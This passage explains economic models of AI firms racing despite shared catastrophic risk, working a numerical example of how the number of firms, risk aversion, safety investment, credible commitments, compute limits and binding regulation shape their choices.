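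If there are enough firms, they keep racing even when achieving this kind of AI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose the firm that wins a race to build an AI gains 20 if all goes well, but there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 60. For a firm with no rivals, building the AI is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60, or −4, so it would not build it. If a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −0.3 × 60, or −18. Joining the race with an even chance of winning is better, at 0.5 × 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60, or −11, provided that joining does not add to the danger.

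Greater risk aversion does not stop the firm from joining the race in this example. With wealth of 100, it has a 30% chance of ending up with 40 whether it races or not, so that part of expected utility is the same for both choices. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that the shared cost of a catastrophe cancels out of the conditions that determine when competitors move.

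Risk aversion matters when the firm's own participation makes a catastrophe more likely. A risk-neutral firm in the example would join the race even if doing so raised the probability of catastrophe from 30% to just under 40%. A firm with logarithmic utility would join only if the probability stayed below about 36%, and a firm with θ = 3 only if it stayed below about 32%.

Greater risk aversion also favours safety when a firm decides how to divide its resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues focus on the number of firms and their resources, but we can work out the effect of risk aversion in the example. A firm that moves resources from speed to safety gives up some of its chance of gaining 20 in return for a lower chance of losing 60. What matters is how bad the loss is compared with how good the prize is:

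[u(100) − u(40)] / [u(120) − u(100)].

This ratio is 3 for a risk-neutral firm, about 5 with logarithmic utility and about 17 with θ = 3. A more risk-averse firm therefore puts more into safety if its rivals' choices stay the same, however likely the catastrophe is. No probability threshold applies because putting more into safety lowers the firm's chance of winning the prize but does not leave it any poorer after a catastrophe.

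In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly leads its competitors to slow down as well, which can leave all the firms better off. A public project that puts safety before speed can have a similar effect.

The effect of limiting firms' access to computing power is less predictable. Giving each firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner, but it can make the technology safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

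The model may also explain why some AI companies call for stricter regulation while spending billions of dollars on the race. Bueno de Mesquita argues that a company can benefit from a rule that binds every firm, because it can then spend more on safety without falling behind its rivals.
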